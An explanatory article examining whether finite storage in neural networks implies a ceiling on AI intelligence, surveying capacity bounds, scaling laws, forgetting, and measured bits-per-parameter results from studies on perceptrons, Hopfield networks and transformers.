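# Whether AI systems have an intelligence ceiling, and the evidence for capacity limits in learned models

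## What capacity is and what the ceiling claim asserts

In machine learning, a model's capacity is the most information it can store about its training data. Capacity is finite because a model is a file of finite length. Some people infer that a full model can gain a new skill only by losing part of an old one, and that machine intelligence therefore has a ceiling, a level of performance that no further improvement of the system can pass. This inference combines three claims: that a single model of fixed size has a limit, that this limit makes skills displace one another, and that AI as a whole has a ceiling. Someone can accept the first claim and still reject the other two, and a different kind of evidence bears on each.

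### Parameters, training and loss

A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations, mostly multiplication and addition, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in those operations. Training sets the values of the parameters, and these values store everything the network retains from its training data. Language models range from small research models with a few thousand parameters to commercial systems with many billions.

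A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss measures how poor the prediction was, and is higher when the model gave the actual next token a lower probability. Measured in bits, the loss is zero if that probability was one, one bit if it was one half, and two bits if it was one quarter. A training program computes the loss on a batch of text, calculates which small change to each parameter would lower it, makes those changes, and moves on to the next batch.

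Developers train models in stages. Pretraining is the long first run on broad data, such as text from the web. Fine-tuning is shorter, later training on something specific. It matters for capacity because it writes new material into parameters that already hold old material. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, for example, Marek, Cho and colleagues took a small Llama model that had already been through pretraining and instruction training and fine-tuned it to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. According to the International AI Safety Report (2026), improvements in AI capabilities increasingly come from work done after the initial training.

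### Why every stored model is finite

A parameter stored in b bits can take 2^b values, so a model with N such parameters can be in at most 2^(Nb) states. Three parameters of two bits each, for example, give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 states. If this model could be trained on any of 65 different training sets, at least two of them would produce the same state, so someone who has only the finished model cannot always tell which set produced it. A model with 64 states therefore holds at most six bits of information about its training data (2^6 = 64), and a model with 2^(Nb) states holds at most Nb bits.

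*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) uses this standard count to estimate how many examples a learner needs, since d parameters of 64 bits each give at most 2^(64d) distinct predictors. The textbook also shows by example that the bound depends on the limited precision of the parameters. Take a predictor with a single parameter θ that labels a point x as 1 or 0 according to the sign of sin(θx). For any n, there is a set of n points that this predictor can label in every possible way, given the right θ. One parameter with unlimited digits could therefore store a list of labels of any length. The bound holds for real computers because they store only a limited number of digits.

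Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, turn the idea into a definition. Write H(X) for the uncertainty about a dataset before anyone looks at the model, and H(X | model) for the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference,

H(X) − H(X | model),

is the information about the data that the model contains. Capacity is the largest value this difference can reach when one tries every possible source of data. It can never be more than the information in the model itself, and hence never more than Nb bits. It can be a good deal less. Capacity in this sense belongs to a kind of model together with a method of training it, and a method may leave much of the theoretical room unused. Morris and colleagues measured about 3.6 bits per parameter in models whose parameters took up 16 bits each.

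In *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) invented people with four attributes each: one of 7 birthplaces, one of 16,800 birth dates, one of 213 addresses and one of 100 occupations. That makes about 2.5 billion possible combinations per person, or a little over 31 bits. If the attributes are arbitrary, so that one person's attributes don't help to predict another's, a model with 16-bit parameters needs at least two parameters for each person it is to recall perfectly. Recalling a million people therefore takes about two million parameters, and the requirement grows linearly with the number of people. Real facts are less arbitrary (someone's country helps to predict their age, for example), which lowers the number of bits per fact, but Houliston and colleagues argue that the growth is still linear.

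Even a large model file is small compared with the text used to train it. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that takes up about 32 gigabytes on disk and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its file has 256 billion bits, or roughly one for every 59 tokens. The model cannot store all that text word for word, so it has to keep some of it, drop most of it, and find regularities that stand in for the rest.

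### Forgetting, interference and transfer

When a learner takes up a new skill, three different things can happen to another skill, and people often conflate them when arguing about capacity. A student of Spanish can illustrate them.

Forgetting is a fall in performance on earlier material after later training on something else, so identifying it requires comparing the same student at two times. For example, a student might pass a Spanish exam in June, study only Italian for the next year, and then get a lower mark when she retakes the Spanish exam.

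Suppose instead that she studies both languages in the same year, while a classmate spends the same hours on Spanish and takes no Italian. She does worse in Spanish than the classmate, perhaps because she mixes up the Spanish *burro* (donkey) with the Italian *burro* (butter). This is interference, in which a learner does worse at one task because she is learning another at the same time.

She may also do better than the classmate. Spanish and Italian share a great deal of grammar and thousands of word roots, so studying Italian also teaches her some Spanish. This improvement on one task from learning another is called transfer. She may confuse some words and benefit from knowing others, so her exam mark shows only the net effect of interference and transfer.

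The word "interference" has a somewhat different sense in the psychology of memory, where it means that similar memories blur together, regardless of when the person acquired them. Astral Codex Ten's *Skills Plateau Because Of Decay And Interference* uses it to explain why doctors and writers stop improving after some years of practice. The essay includes an anecdote about a man who could learn only twenty Spanish words a day but could learn another twenty Chinese words on the same day. This is only one man's report, but if it is right, he didn't stop at twenty because he had run out of room overall, so a plateau alone is poor evidence that a learner has reached its capacity.

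### The scaling law

Researchers who train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text find that the loss falls in a regular way, and they fit a formula to it. Such a formula is a scaling law. Its usual form is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E, A, B, a and b are positive constants which the researchers estimate from the training runs.

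E is the irreducible loss. Neither a person nor a model can know what word comes after "my sister's name is", however much either has read. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) identifies E with the uncertainty about the output that remains once the input is known. The term A/N^a is the loss from the model's limited size. If a were one half, quadrupling the number of parameters would halve this loss. The term B/D^b is the corresponding loss from limited data.

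Learning theory has older names for these parts. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use "approximation error" for the error of the best predictor a given kind of model can express, and "estimation error" for the extra error from choosing a predictor based on a limited sample. Their approximation error includes the unavoidable error, which the scaling law puts in a separate term. Majumdar uses the same names for the size and data terms but derives a law in which only the larger term counts, so the loss depends on whichever of size and data is scarcer. On this account, the familiar sum is a special case that holds when the two are in balance.

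The formula distinguishes a limit on one model from a limit on all models. If N is fixed and the data grows without limit, the loss approaches E + A/N^a and never reaches E. If N also grows without limit, the loss approaches E, which depends on the text and not on any particular model. The formula does not describe individual skills, because L is an average over all the text and can fall while performance on a particular task gets worse.

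### The ceiling claim in five steps

Written out in full, the argument from finite storage to a ceiling looks like this:

1. A model's storage is finite.
2. Trained models are full, or nearly full.
3. Different skills draw on the same storage and cannot share it.
4. So a new skill displaces an old one: the model gains the new skill only by losing some of the old.
5. So intelligence has a maximum.

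This is a reconstruction. Published work argues for parts of the chain, usually with conditions attached, and the conditions matter.

Step 1 is the counting bound, and there is no good reason to dispute it. Step 2, that trained models are full, is an empirical claim that is true of some models and not others. Marek and colleagues report that developers who want the lowest loss for a given amount of computation train on roughly 7 to 20 tokens per parameter, while those who want a small model that is cheap to run may use up to 60,000. A model is saturated when training has left little of its capacity spare. Small models with very long training come close to saturation, and Marek and colleagues find that they have to overwrite old material to take in new, while larger models, or models with shorter training, can take in new material with little loss of the old.

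Step 3 is the claim that skills compete for the same room and have nothing in common that the model could store once and use twice. The second part is the doubtful one. *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence*, by Turner, Arumugam and colleagues, illustrates this with an agent that moves left or right along a row of cells to collect two rewards. If both rewards lie to the right, the agent can always go right and needs no information about where it is. If one reward lies at each end, it has to go right in some places and left in others, which takes one bit. An agent with less than one bit must settle for one direction and give up the other reward. Turner and colleagues conclude that capacity bounds general intelligence, which agrees with the ceiling claim to that extent. But their trade-off appears only when capacity is short and the tasks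 call for conflicting actions. When tasks resemble each other, the agent can do both with the same few bits.

Step 4, the displacement claim, is one possible explanation of forgetting. Forgetting is an observed drop in performance on an old task, and the displacement claim attributes it to the model not having room for both the old task and the new one. But training can also overwrite what the old task needs while capacity remains unused. Wu (2026), in *Representational Acquisition Under Bounded Resources*, proves a related result for an abstract memory made of binary cells. If an update overwrites cells without reading any first, the old content is guaranteed to survive only if it can be recovered from the cells the update leaves unchanged. The amount of storage is therefore a separate constraint from the information an updater needs before it can write safely. Wu's cells are not neurons,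 and Wu cautions that the results need a justified translation before they apply to a neural network. Even without that translation, a drop in an old skill does not establish that the model was full.

That leaves step 5. For a single model of fixed size, working alone, some maximum follows directly from step 1, without steps 2 to 4. The model has at most 2^(Nb) states, so on any given test at least one state does as well as any other, and the model cannot do better than that. The number of states doesn't show how high this best score is, and it might be far above anything training has reached so far. Steps 2 to 4 are meant to add that existing models are already at or near their limit.

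The argument applies to machine intelligence in general only if we also assume that nobody can make the system larger or give it memory outside its parameters. Without that assumption, step 5 does not follow even if everything before it is true. A model with twice the parameters has twice the bound, and developers have been building larger models for years. Houliston and colleagues call their own result a hard capacity ceiling, but say it holds "without architectural changes or external memory". They also prove that a small transformer (the network design behind most language models) can recall any number of facts if it can query a database. The size it needs depends on how many kinds of attribute there are, not on how many people the database lists. In their experiments, models that had to store the facts in their parameters needed more parameters as the number of facts grew, while the requirement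 levelled off at around a thousand facts for models that could look them up.

A defender of the ceiling could fairly reply that the theorem is about facts, and that a skill may not be something one can look up. Owning a database of chess games does not make someone a strong player. So outside memory removes the limit on recall, but how much it helps with other abilities is a separate question. This reply does not rule out building a larger model.

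An agent can be smaller than its world at every size it reaches and still be able to grow. This weakens another possible defence of the premise, that no system can grow without end because each is part of a finite world, or at least smaller than the world it is in. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) starts from a similar idea, the "big world hypothesis". On this hypothesis, an agent that is part of its environment always has less capacity than the environment, and so may have no room for the best fixed solution to its problems. The paper concludes that such an agent should keep adapting as its experience changes, which does not imply that its capacity has a maximum.

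## Four views of whether capacity limits intelligence

Researchers agree that a model's storage is finite but disagree about whether this limits its intelligence. Most of their positions fall under four views. On the fixed-budget view, a full model has to overwrite old material to learn anything new. On the training-method view, models lose old skills mostly because of how developers train them, and seldom because they have run out of room. On the shared-structure view, skills have so much in common that learning one usually helps with others, and the remaining competition between skills fades as models grow. On the external-limits view, intelligence has ceilings that come from computation, unpredictability and physics rather than from a model's storage. This grouping is rough, since one person can hold several of these views.

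### The fixed-budget view

One view is that a model that can hold a million bits must, once full, lose an old bit for each new one it stores. In the strong version of this view, every gain brings an equal loss, even when the model has spare capacity. In the weak version, a model has to lose something only once it is full.

The closest published result to the strong version is a theorem about learning in general. Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, proved that good performance in some learning situations must come with an equal amount of bad performance in others. For example, suppose a learner has seen three mushrooms, each labeled edible or poisonous, and has to guess the label of a fourth. For every possible world in which the guess is right, there is another that differs only in the fourth mushroom's label, so the same guess is wrong. If we count all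 these worlds equally, every learner is right exactly half the time. Researchers call results of this kind "no free lunch" theorems.

*For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?* accepts the proof but objects to adding up performance over all conceivable worlds without regard to how probable each one is. That makes sense only if the universe is uniformly random. In the actual universe, mushrooms that look alike tend to be alike. A learner that relies on this does well, and the worlds where it would do badly don't exist. The theorem applies equally to a learner with unlimited memory, so it isn't about storage. When all worlds count equally, the first three mushrooms carry no information about the fourth, however much the learner can remember.

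An exact zero-sum law also holds for kernel regression, a method that predicts the value at a new point from its similarity to the training points. AIhub's *A first principles theory of neural network generalization* (2021) describes a way to score how well the method learns each basic pattern it can represent. The scores always add up to the number of training examples, so with 500 examples they total 500, and a gain on one pattern means a loss on others. The amount of data sets this total, so collecting more examples raises it.

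Researchers who apply the idea to neural network capacity are more careful. Marek and colleagues restrict it to models close to saturation, such as one that had to trade performance in English against performance in Spanish. The trade-off that Turner and colleagues derive also depends on scarce capacity and conflicting tasks.

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) compares a well-trained model to someone trying to fit the most value into a knapsack. The models in the study learned from a mixture of web text and invented biographies. In the theory, each unit of capacity goes wherever it lowers the total loss the most. Suppose one more unit would lower the loss by 3 if used for web text and by 2 if used for biographies. Then the biographies get nothing, and longer training on the same mixture doesn't change that. A larger model has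 already learned the most valuable regularities in the web text, so another unit used there might lower the loss by only 1, and the model starts storing biographies. The experiments showed such a jump, with models below a certain size memorising almost none of the biographies and models above it memorising most of them. On this account, skills and facts do compete for capacity, but what the model leaves out would reduce the loss less than what it learns.

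Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, extend the view to intelligence in general. They argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so specialists will outperform it. They say an AI that predicts how proteins fold and also folds laundry will probably be worse at proteins than a protein specialist, unless it contains something like a specialist. But they grant that tasks with a common structure can help each other, and that tasks interfere with each other when they "compete for representational capacity" or pull the parameters in conflicting directions. This is again the weak version. They do not infer a ceiling from it either, since the goal they propose for the field is an AI that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do.

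Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had objected to an earlier version of this argument. They said the human brain is general in the way a computer is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both statements can be true, because the objection applies to a learner whose memory keeps growing and the reply applies to one whose memory is fixed. The appeal to infinitely many tasks is less convincing, because nobody needs a system that can do infinitely many things. For a finite list of useful tasks, the share of capacity left for each depends on the number of tasks and how much they overlap.

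Some work on continual learning, the study of systems that never stop training, also assumes fixed capacity. If an agent has to keep adapting because its world is too big for it, as in *The World Is Bigger!*, some forgetting is a sensible use of limited capacity. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes that in a good test environment for such agents, the best agent of any finite capacity never stops learning, and increasing an agent's capacity never brings diminishing returns. Every agent in such a world has a limit, but a larger agent always does better, which is hard to reconcile with a ceiling on agents in general.

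### The training-method view

On the training-method view, the way neural networks are trained causes most of their forgetting. It is like saving a new document under an old one's name, which erases the old one even if the disk is almost empty. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the current batch. If that batch contains only new material, the loss doesn't measure damage to old skills, and training may overwrite them while the model still has capacity to spare.

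Marek and colleagues hold the fixed-budget view for saturated models and the training-method view for the rest. They treat forgetting as a change in a model's outputs on old data. The remedy is to make such changes count in the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = loss on the new task + λ × loss on old material

λ sets the weight of the old material, and ordinary fine-tuning amounts to setting it to zero. If the model has enough capacity, some choice of parameters gives the right answers on the new task and leaves the answers on old inputs unchanged. The extra term pushes training toward those parameters. Marek and colleagues therefore reject the common belief that learning and retention inherently conflict.

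Researchers who blame the training method disagree about which part of it is at fault. Some, including Shenfeld and Chen, blame training on answers the model did not produce. They recommend training the model on its own outputs, so that the training material changes along with the model. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute this and blame the settings, chiefly the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. They found that two runs of ordinary fine-tuning could make almost the same gain on a new task while one lost far more of the old skills than the other. This counts against the fixed-budget view if similar scores mean that the two runs stored similar amounts of new material, because lack of room should then have hurt both about equally.

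How much room a new skill needs also matters. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it, then ask how long that program must be if it can use an existing model's parameters. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so they look for short programs that work, which gives an upper bound. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes (about 1.2 million bits) was enough for strong performance. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, the smallest model in the study, with 3 billion parameters, would hold about 11 billion bits, roughly nine thousand times as much.

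That comparison suggests that lack of room is an unlikely cause of most forgetting, but it is weaker for models fresh from pretraining. These could need programs of up to gigabytes to reach their best scores, and a gigabyte is 8 billion bits, which is not small next to 11 billion. The requirement fell by several orders of magnitude after further training. A new skill takes few bits to add when a model already has most of what the skill requires, and the shared-structure view is mainly about how often this is the case.

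### The shared-structure view

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a talk about compression that a good compressor, given two data sets together, will find and exploit the patterns they share, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning*. In a transcript, *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*, he says that compressing two files together should produce a result no bigger than the combined size of the two files compressed separately, and that any saving measures the structure they share. He applies this to neural networks by describing a network as a kind of small computer and training as a search for a program it can run. This analogy does not guarantee that training finds the best program.

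Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, use the same idea to answer the argument that every problem needs its own specialist. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. Almost all possible data can barely be compressed. Of all strings of a given length, at most one in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string. A no-free-lunch theorem therefore averages almost entirely over patternless data, from which nobody could learn anything. Real data compress well, and Goldblum and colleagues argue that data from very different fields are simple in similar ways. As evidence, they gave networks designed for recognising images tables of figures about airline delays and clicks on advertisements, and the networks learned these too.

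This is good evidence that one kind of network suits many kinds of problem, but not that a single trained network can hold all the solutions at once, since each data set could have its own network. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) address that question more directly in *Beyond Language Modeling*. They train single networks on both text and visual data, and report minimal interference and some benefit. In principle, how much one network can hold depends on how the capacity its skills require adds up.

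### What two skills cost together

Write K(A) for the number of bits in the shortest description of skill A, and K(B | A) for the number of bits it takes to describe skill B to someone who already has A. Then

K(A, B) = K(A) + K(B | A).

The bits for A and B together are the bits for A plus the bits for B once A is known. Grünwald and Vitányi (2010), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, give this as a theorem about strings of bits. It holds up to a constant that does not depend on the strings, provided that "A is known" means knowing the shortest description of A. The saving from describing the two together is

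K(A) + K(B) − K(A, B),

which *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains as the number of bits of description that A and B can share. The saving is the same in both directions, so A helps with B exactly as much as B helps with A.

For example, let A be a random list of a thousand bits and B the same list backwards. Describing either one takes about a thousand bits, but describing both takes only slightly more, because the instruction "reverse it" produces B from A.

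Suppose a model has a capacity of 100 bits and two skills need 60 bits each. Both fit only if they share at least 20 bits, and at exactly 20 they fill the model. If they share 30 bits, the second skill needs only 30 more bits once the model has the first, so both fit in 60 + 30 = 90 bits. If they share nothing, they need 60 + 60 = 120 bits, so the model must leave out at least 20 bits of one or the other.

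Sharing only delays the conflict. If several 60-bit skills all use the same 30-bit core, the first takes 60 bits and each further one takes 30, so a third skill brings the total to 120 and the model is too small. If the third skill were mostly a combination of the first two and added only 10 new bits, it would still fit. A larger model also helps. A model with 200 bits of capacity has room for five skills that share the core, or for three that share nothing. Competition among any fixed set of skills therefore fades as models grow, because the skills need the same number of bits while the capacity increases.

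The fixed-budget and shared-structure views are both compatible with this arithmetic. They disagree about how large K(B | A) usually is, and the answer may depend on the material. The invented people in Houliston and colleagues' experiment are an extreme case that fits the fixed-budget view. Each new person requires the full 31 bits, because knowing one person's birthplace doesn't help predict another's. A second programming language is at the other extreme and fits the shared-structure view, because its loops, variables and functions are much like those of the first.

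The argument also assumes more efficiency than a real network may have. Training may not find the shortest description, and could store the common core twice, using 120 bits where 90 would do. The formula also leaves out interference. Knowing A can never lengthen the shortest description of B by more than the constant, but in a real network one skill sometimes makes another worse. So even when the description lengths establish that two skills can fit into a model, experiments are needed to find out whether training gets them to fit.

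### The external-limits view

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) ask what an AI still could not do if it had as much memory and computing power as anyone could want and were limited only by the laws of physics. They give two reasons why such a system might barely outperform a person at some task. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe. Or it may be so hard that nothing could do it well, like forecasting the weather months ahead, because tiny uncertainties grow until they swamp the forecast. These ceilings apply to particular abilities, and Heninger and Johnson say that there are undoubtedly many other tasks with ample room above the human level.

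Computation also sets limits. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that for some general classes of planning problem, the worst cases quickly become too hard for any practical computer. An agent can often avoid this difficulty by restricting itself to problems whose structure makes them easier to solve, which they give as another reason to specialise.

The forum essay *Limits to Learning* argues that the limit on intelligence is data. It says people outdo chimpanzees mainly because they can copy what earlier generations discovered by trial and error, and that an AI will depend on accumulated experience in the same way. The Go program AlphaGo Zero overtook human players within days, but it could generate as many practice games as it needed by playing against itself, and data about most of reality can't be generated this way. This is a serious argument about how fast a system can learn something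 new, but it applies less clearly to how much the system can eventually know, because data accumulate.

A ceiling could also exist but be very far away. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book about superintelligence, grants that intelligence is not a single quantity and that progress can run into bottlenecks. It argues that this gives no reason to expect AI to stop near the human range, since humans far outstrip chimpanzees despite having many limitations of their own. The Asilomar AI Principles, guidelines for AI development, advise against strong assumptions about upper limits in either direction because there is no consensus. In *How Smart Can AI Get?* (Conn, 2017), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy defends this advice as a precaution, saying that if we prepare for maximally capable AI and turn out to be wrong, we will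 still be in good shape. This is a sound reason to prepare for very capable AI, but it isn't evidence about where the limits are.

### Which steps each view accepts

The argument for a ceiling has five steps: (1) storage is finite, (2) trained models are full, (3) skills cannot share storage, (4) a new skill therefore displaces an old one, and (5) intelligence therefore has a maximum. All four views accept step 1. Only the strong fixed-budget view requires steps 2 to 4 to hold without exception, and even if they do, step 5 follows only for a model that cannot grow.

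| View | Steps it accepts | Steps it denies |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget, strong version | 1 to 4 for every model; 5 for a model that cannot grow | None |
| Fixed budget, weak version | 1; 2 and 4 for saturated models; 3 where tasks conflict or have little in common | 2 and 4 for models with spare capacity |
| Training method | 1 | 2 for most models that forget, and so 4 as the usual explanation of forgetting |
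| Shared structure | 1 | 3, and so 4 as a general rule |
| External limits | 1; the conclusion of 5 for particular abilities | The inference from 1–4 to 5 |

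## How many bits a trained model can store

A model with N parameters of b bits each can store at most Nb bits, a limit called the counting bound. Trained models store less than this, and researchers measure how much by training models on random data. No item in random data helps predict another, so a model can do better than guessing only on items it has stored. Transformers store between 1 and 4 bits per parameter in most of these tests. Mathematicians and physicists worked out the limits for some simpler networks decades ago.

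### Two random labels per weight

The simplest trainable network is the perceptron, or linear threshold unit. It multiplies each of its d input numbers by an adjustable weight, or parameter, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. Suppose someone draws N random patterns of d numbers each and labels every pattern 1 or −1 by tossing a coin. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, worked out how often there are weights that reproduce all the labels.

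There are 2^N ways to label N patterns. As long as no d of the patterns are linearly dependent, a unit with d weights can reproduce exactly

C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)]

of these labelings. With two weights, that is all 4 labelings of two patterns, 6 of the 8 labelings of three patterns, and 8 of the 16 labelings of four. In general, the unit can reproduce every labeling of up to d patterns and exactly half the labelings of 2d patterns. The drop around 2d gets steeper as the unit gets larger. With a thousand weights, the formula gives a success rate of about 99 percent for 1,900 patterns and less than 2 percent for 2,100. Cover therefore takes 2d as the unit's natural capacity. A random label is one bit, so this comes to two bits per weight.

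The weights in this calculation can have unlimited digits. With such weights, the sine predictor described earlier can store a list of labels of any length in one parameter, but a perceptron can still store only two random labels per weight. A network's form can therefore limit how much it stores even when its parameters have unlimited precision.

The physicist Elizabeth Gardner reached the same figure in the late 1980s by calculating what fraction of the possible weight settings reproduces a given set of random patterns, and how many patterns it takes to shrink that fraction to zero. According to *The space of interactions in neural networks* (1989), the set of weights that work is convex in this case, and good training algorithms can reach the limit. Nobody has a similar guarantee for transformers, so a transformer's true capacity may be higher than the most that training has managed to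 store in it.

### The collapse of the Hopfield network

A Hopfield network is a model of memory with N neurons, each set to +1 or −1, and a weighted connection between every two of them. Storing a pattern adds 1/N to the weight between two neurons if they have the same value in the pattern, and subtracts 1/N if they have different values. To recall the pattern, the network starts from a damaged copy of it. Each neuron then repeatedly takes the sign of the weighted sum of the others' values until nothing changes. If recall works, the neurons end up in the original pattern or very close to it.

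All the patterns share the same connections. While the network recalls one of them, the rest add a random disturbance to every neuron's sum that grows with the number of patterns. John Hopfield had concluded from simulations that recall works up to between 0.1 and 0.2 patterns per neuron and then gets worse quickly. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, calculated the limit for very large networks as 0.138 patterns per neuron. At the limit, the network still settles into a state that differs from the stored pattern in only about 1.5 percent of the neurons, but just above it, no such state exists for any of the patterns.

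A network of a thousand neurons can store about 138 patterns. If someone stores 200, the network loses all of them, not just the 62 over the limit. This is the clearest case for the fixed-budget view, on which a full model has to lose old material to take in anything new. The patterns are random, so they have nothing in common that the network could store once and reuse, and each new pattern disturbs all the old ones. Adding patterns past the limit therefore destroys more old material than the view requires.

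Well below its limit, however, this network can store new patterns with almost no increase in errors, so the strong version of the view, that every gain brings an equal loss, is false here. Amit and colleagues derive a formula for lightly loaded networks that gives about four wrong neurons in a million at 0.05 patterns per neuron, and fewer than one in a thousand at 0.1.

The limit also depends on the storage rule. Hopfield's rule sets the weights by a fixed formula, without testing whether recall works. A training method that could choose each neuron's incoming weights freely would be training N perceptrons with about N inputs each. By Gardner's result, they could hold about 2N random patterns, more than fourteen times as many as Hopfield's rule can. So the collapse occurs far below the most that the same number of incoming weights could store. It supports the fixed-budget view for one storage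 rule, but it could also be cited as evidence for the training-method view.

Other definitions of capacity give other numbers for the same network. If recall has to be perfect, the limit falls to N/(2 ln N), or about 72 patterns for a thousand neurons. *Information capacity of the Hopfield model* (1985) proves that a Hopfield network can make at most N arbitrary patterns stable, where arbitrary patterns include difficult sets that would rarely come up by chance. Cover's formula has a similar gap between arbitrary and typical cases, since a perceptron can reproduce every labeling of d patterns but only typical labelings of nearly 2d.

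### Counting facts in invented biographies

No exact formula gives the capacity of a language model, so researchers have to measure it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used biographies of invented people. Each person has a birth date, a birth city, a university, a field of study, an employer and a pronoun, all chosen at random from fixed lists, such as 200 cities and 300 universities. The biographies also give the city where the person works, but the employer determines it, so it adds no information. Multiplying the options gives about 2^47.6 combinations, so describing one person takes about 47.6 bits.

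A program turns each person's attributes into English sentences in random order, using 50 templates per attribute. The model sees the same facts about a person many times but almost never in the same text. This variety matters because Allen-Zhu and Li want to measure knowledge the model can use, and a model that always sees the same wording may learn to recite it without being able to answer questions about it.

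They count the bits by looking at the loss on the facts alone. A model that knows nothing about someone's birth city can do no better than give each of the 200 cities equal probability, for a loss of log2(200), or about 7.6 bits. If the loss on that city is 0.6 bits after training, the model has stored 7 bits about it. The loss on filler such as "she spent her early years in" doesn't count. Adding up the savings gives

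bits stored = N × (log2 N0 − name loss) + N × (47.6 − attribute loss)

where N is the number of people, N0 is the number of possible names (160 million), and both losses are averages per person, in bits. The first term is there because the model also has to learn which names belong to real entries in the data. For a million people, the names add up to 7.3 bits each, so perfect knowledge comes to about 55 million bits in total.

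Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, apart from small correction terms, a model needs at least this many bits in its parameters to reach the losses it does. The proof has to average over random datasets because, for one fixed dataset, someone could write the answers into the program that runs the model, and the parameters would not have to store anything.

They trained GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on facts about 10,000 to 10 million people. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Models learned nearly all the facts if storing them all required at most 1.8 bits per parameter. By that rule, about 30 million parameters are enough for the million people above. Capacity stayed at about 2 bits per parameter when they changed the number of attributes, the length of the values or the number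 of options.

When each fact appeared only 100 times in training, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter, leaving some of their capacity unused. An exposure is one appearance of a fact, in any wording, so a common fact can get a thousand exposures in a single pass over a large collection of text.

To check that the models could use the facts, Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned them to answer questions about half of the people and then asked about the other half. The models could answer most of what they had memorised, though accuracy dropped modestly for models right at their capacity limit.

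Allen-Zhu and Li also tested how precisely a model has to store its parameters, by training with 16-bit numbers and rounding the parameters afterwards. Rounding to 8 bits had almost no effect, even on models that were already storing 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Rounding to 4 bits reduced this to 0.7 bits per parameter. Four bits is still twice the space needed to store 2 bits of knowledge, so the counting bound does not explain this loss. The rounding method causes it, and they suggest that training with lower-precision numbers from the start may be necessary.

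Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li built one with 32 experts per layer that used about 9 percent of its parameters at a time. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, its capacity was only 1.3 times lower than that of an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters, and after 100 exposures it was 1.5 times lower. It would have been about eleven times lower if only the active parameters could store facts. Storage therefore depends mainly on a model's total size, while the computation needed to run it depends more on the number of active parameters.

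### Storing random strings

A model trained on biographies also has to learn some structure, such as English grammar, that the count leaves out. Morris and colleagues removed all structure by training on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a list of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. Since there is no pattern to learn, anything the model gets right beyond chance must come from memorizing that particular sequence.

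One way to measure memorisation is by compression. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, can use a model's predictions to write a sequence in about −log2(p) bits, where p is the probability the model gives to the whole sequence. For a sequence of 64 tokens, an untrained model that treats all tokens as equally likely gives a code of 704 bits. If a trained model gives every correct token a probability of one half, the code takes one bit per token, or 64 bits. The model has memorised the difference, which is 640 bits.

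Morris and colleagues trained models of up to 20 million parameters on larger and larger sets of sequences. Each model memorised small sets completely. As the sets grew, the total number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off at the model's capacity. A model with 3.7 million parameters levelled off at about 13 million bits, equivalent to about 18,500 complete sequences. Across models, capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter.

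Storage did not collapse as it does in a Hopfield network. One model did store less on the two largest sets, at roughly four fifths and just over half of the plateau. Morris and colleagues expect that longer training would have brought these totals closer to the plateau, because a model sees each sequence less often in a larger set.

Most of these models had 16-bit parameters. Repeating the experiment with 32-bit parameters doubled the size of each model in bits but raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. This agrees with the finding that rounding from 16 bits to 8 does no harm, and it means that the counting bound is far above the practical limit at these precisions.

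The difference between 3.6 bits and the 2 bits for biographies may come partly from the amount of training. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps on 2,048 sequences at a time. At that rate, each sequence in a set of 20,000 appears about 100,000 times, a hundred times as often as the facts in the longer biography runs. The biography models also had to use some capacity for reading English. Neither study separates these causes.

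### Two measurements from 2026

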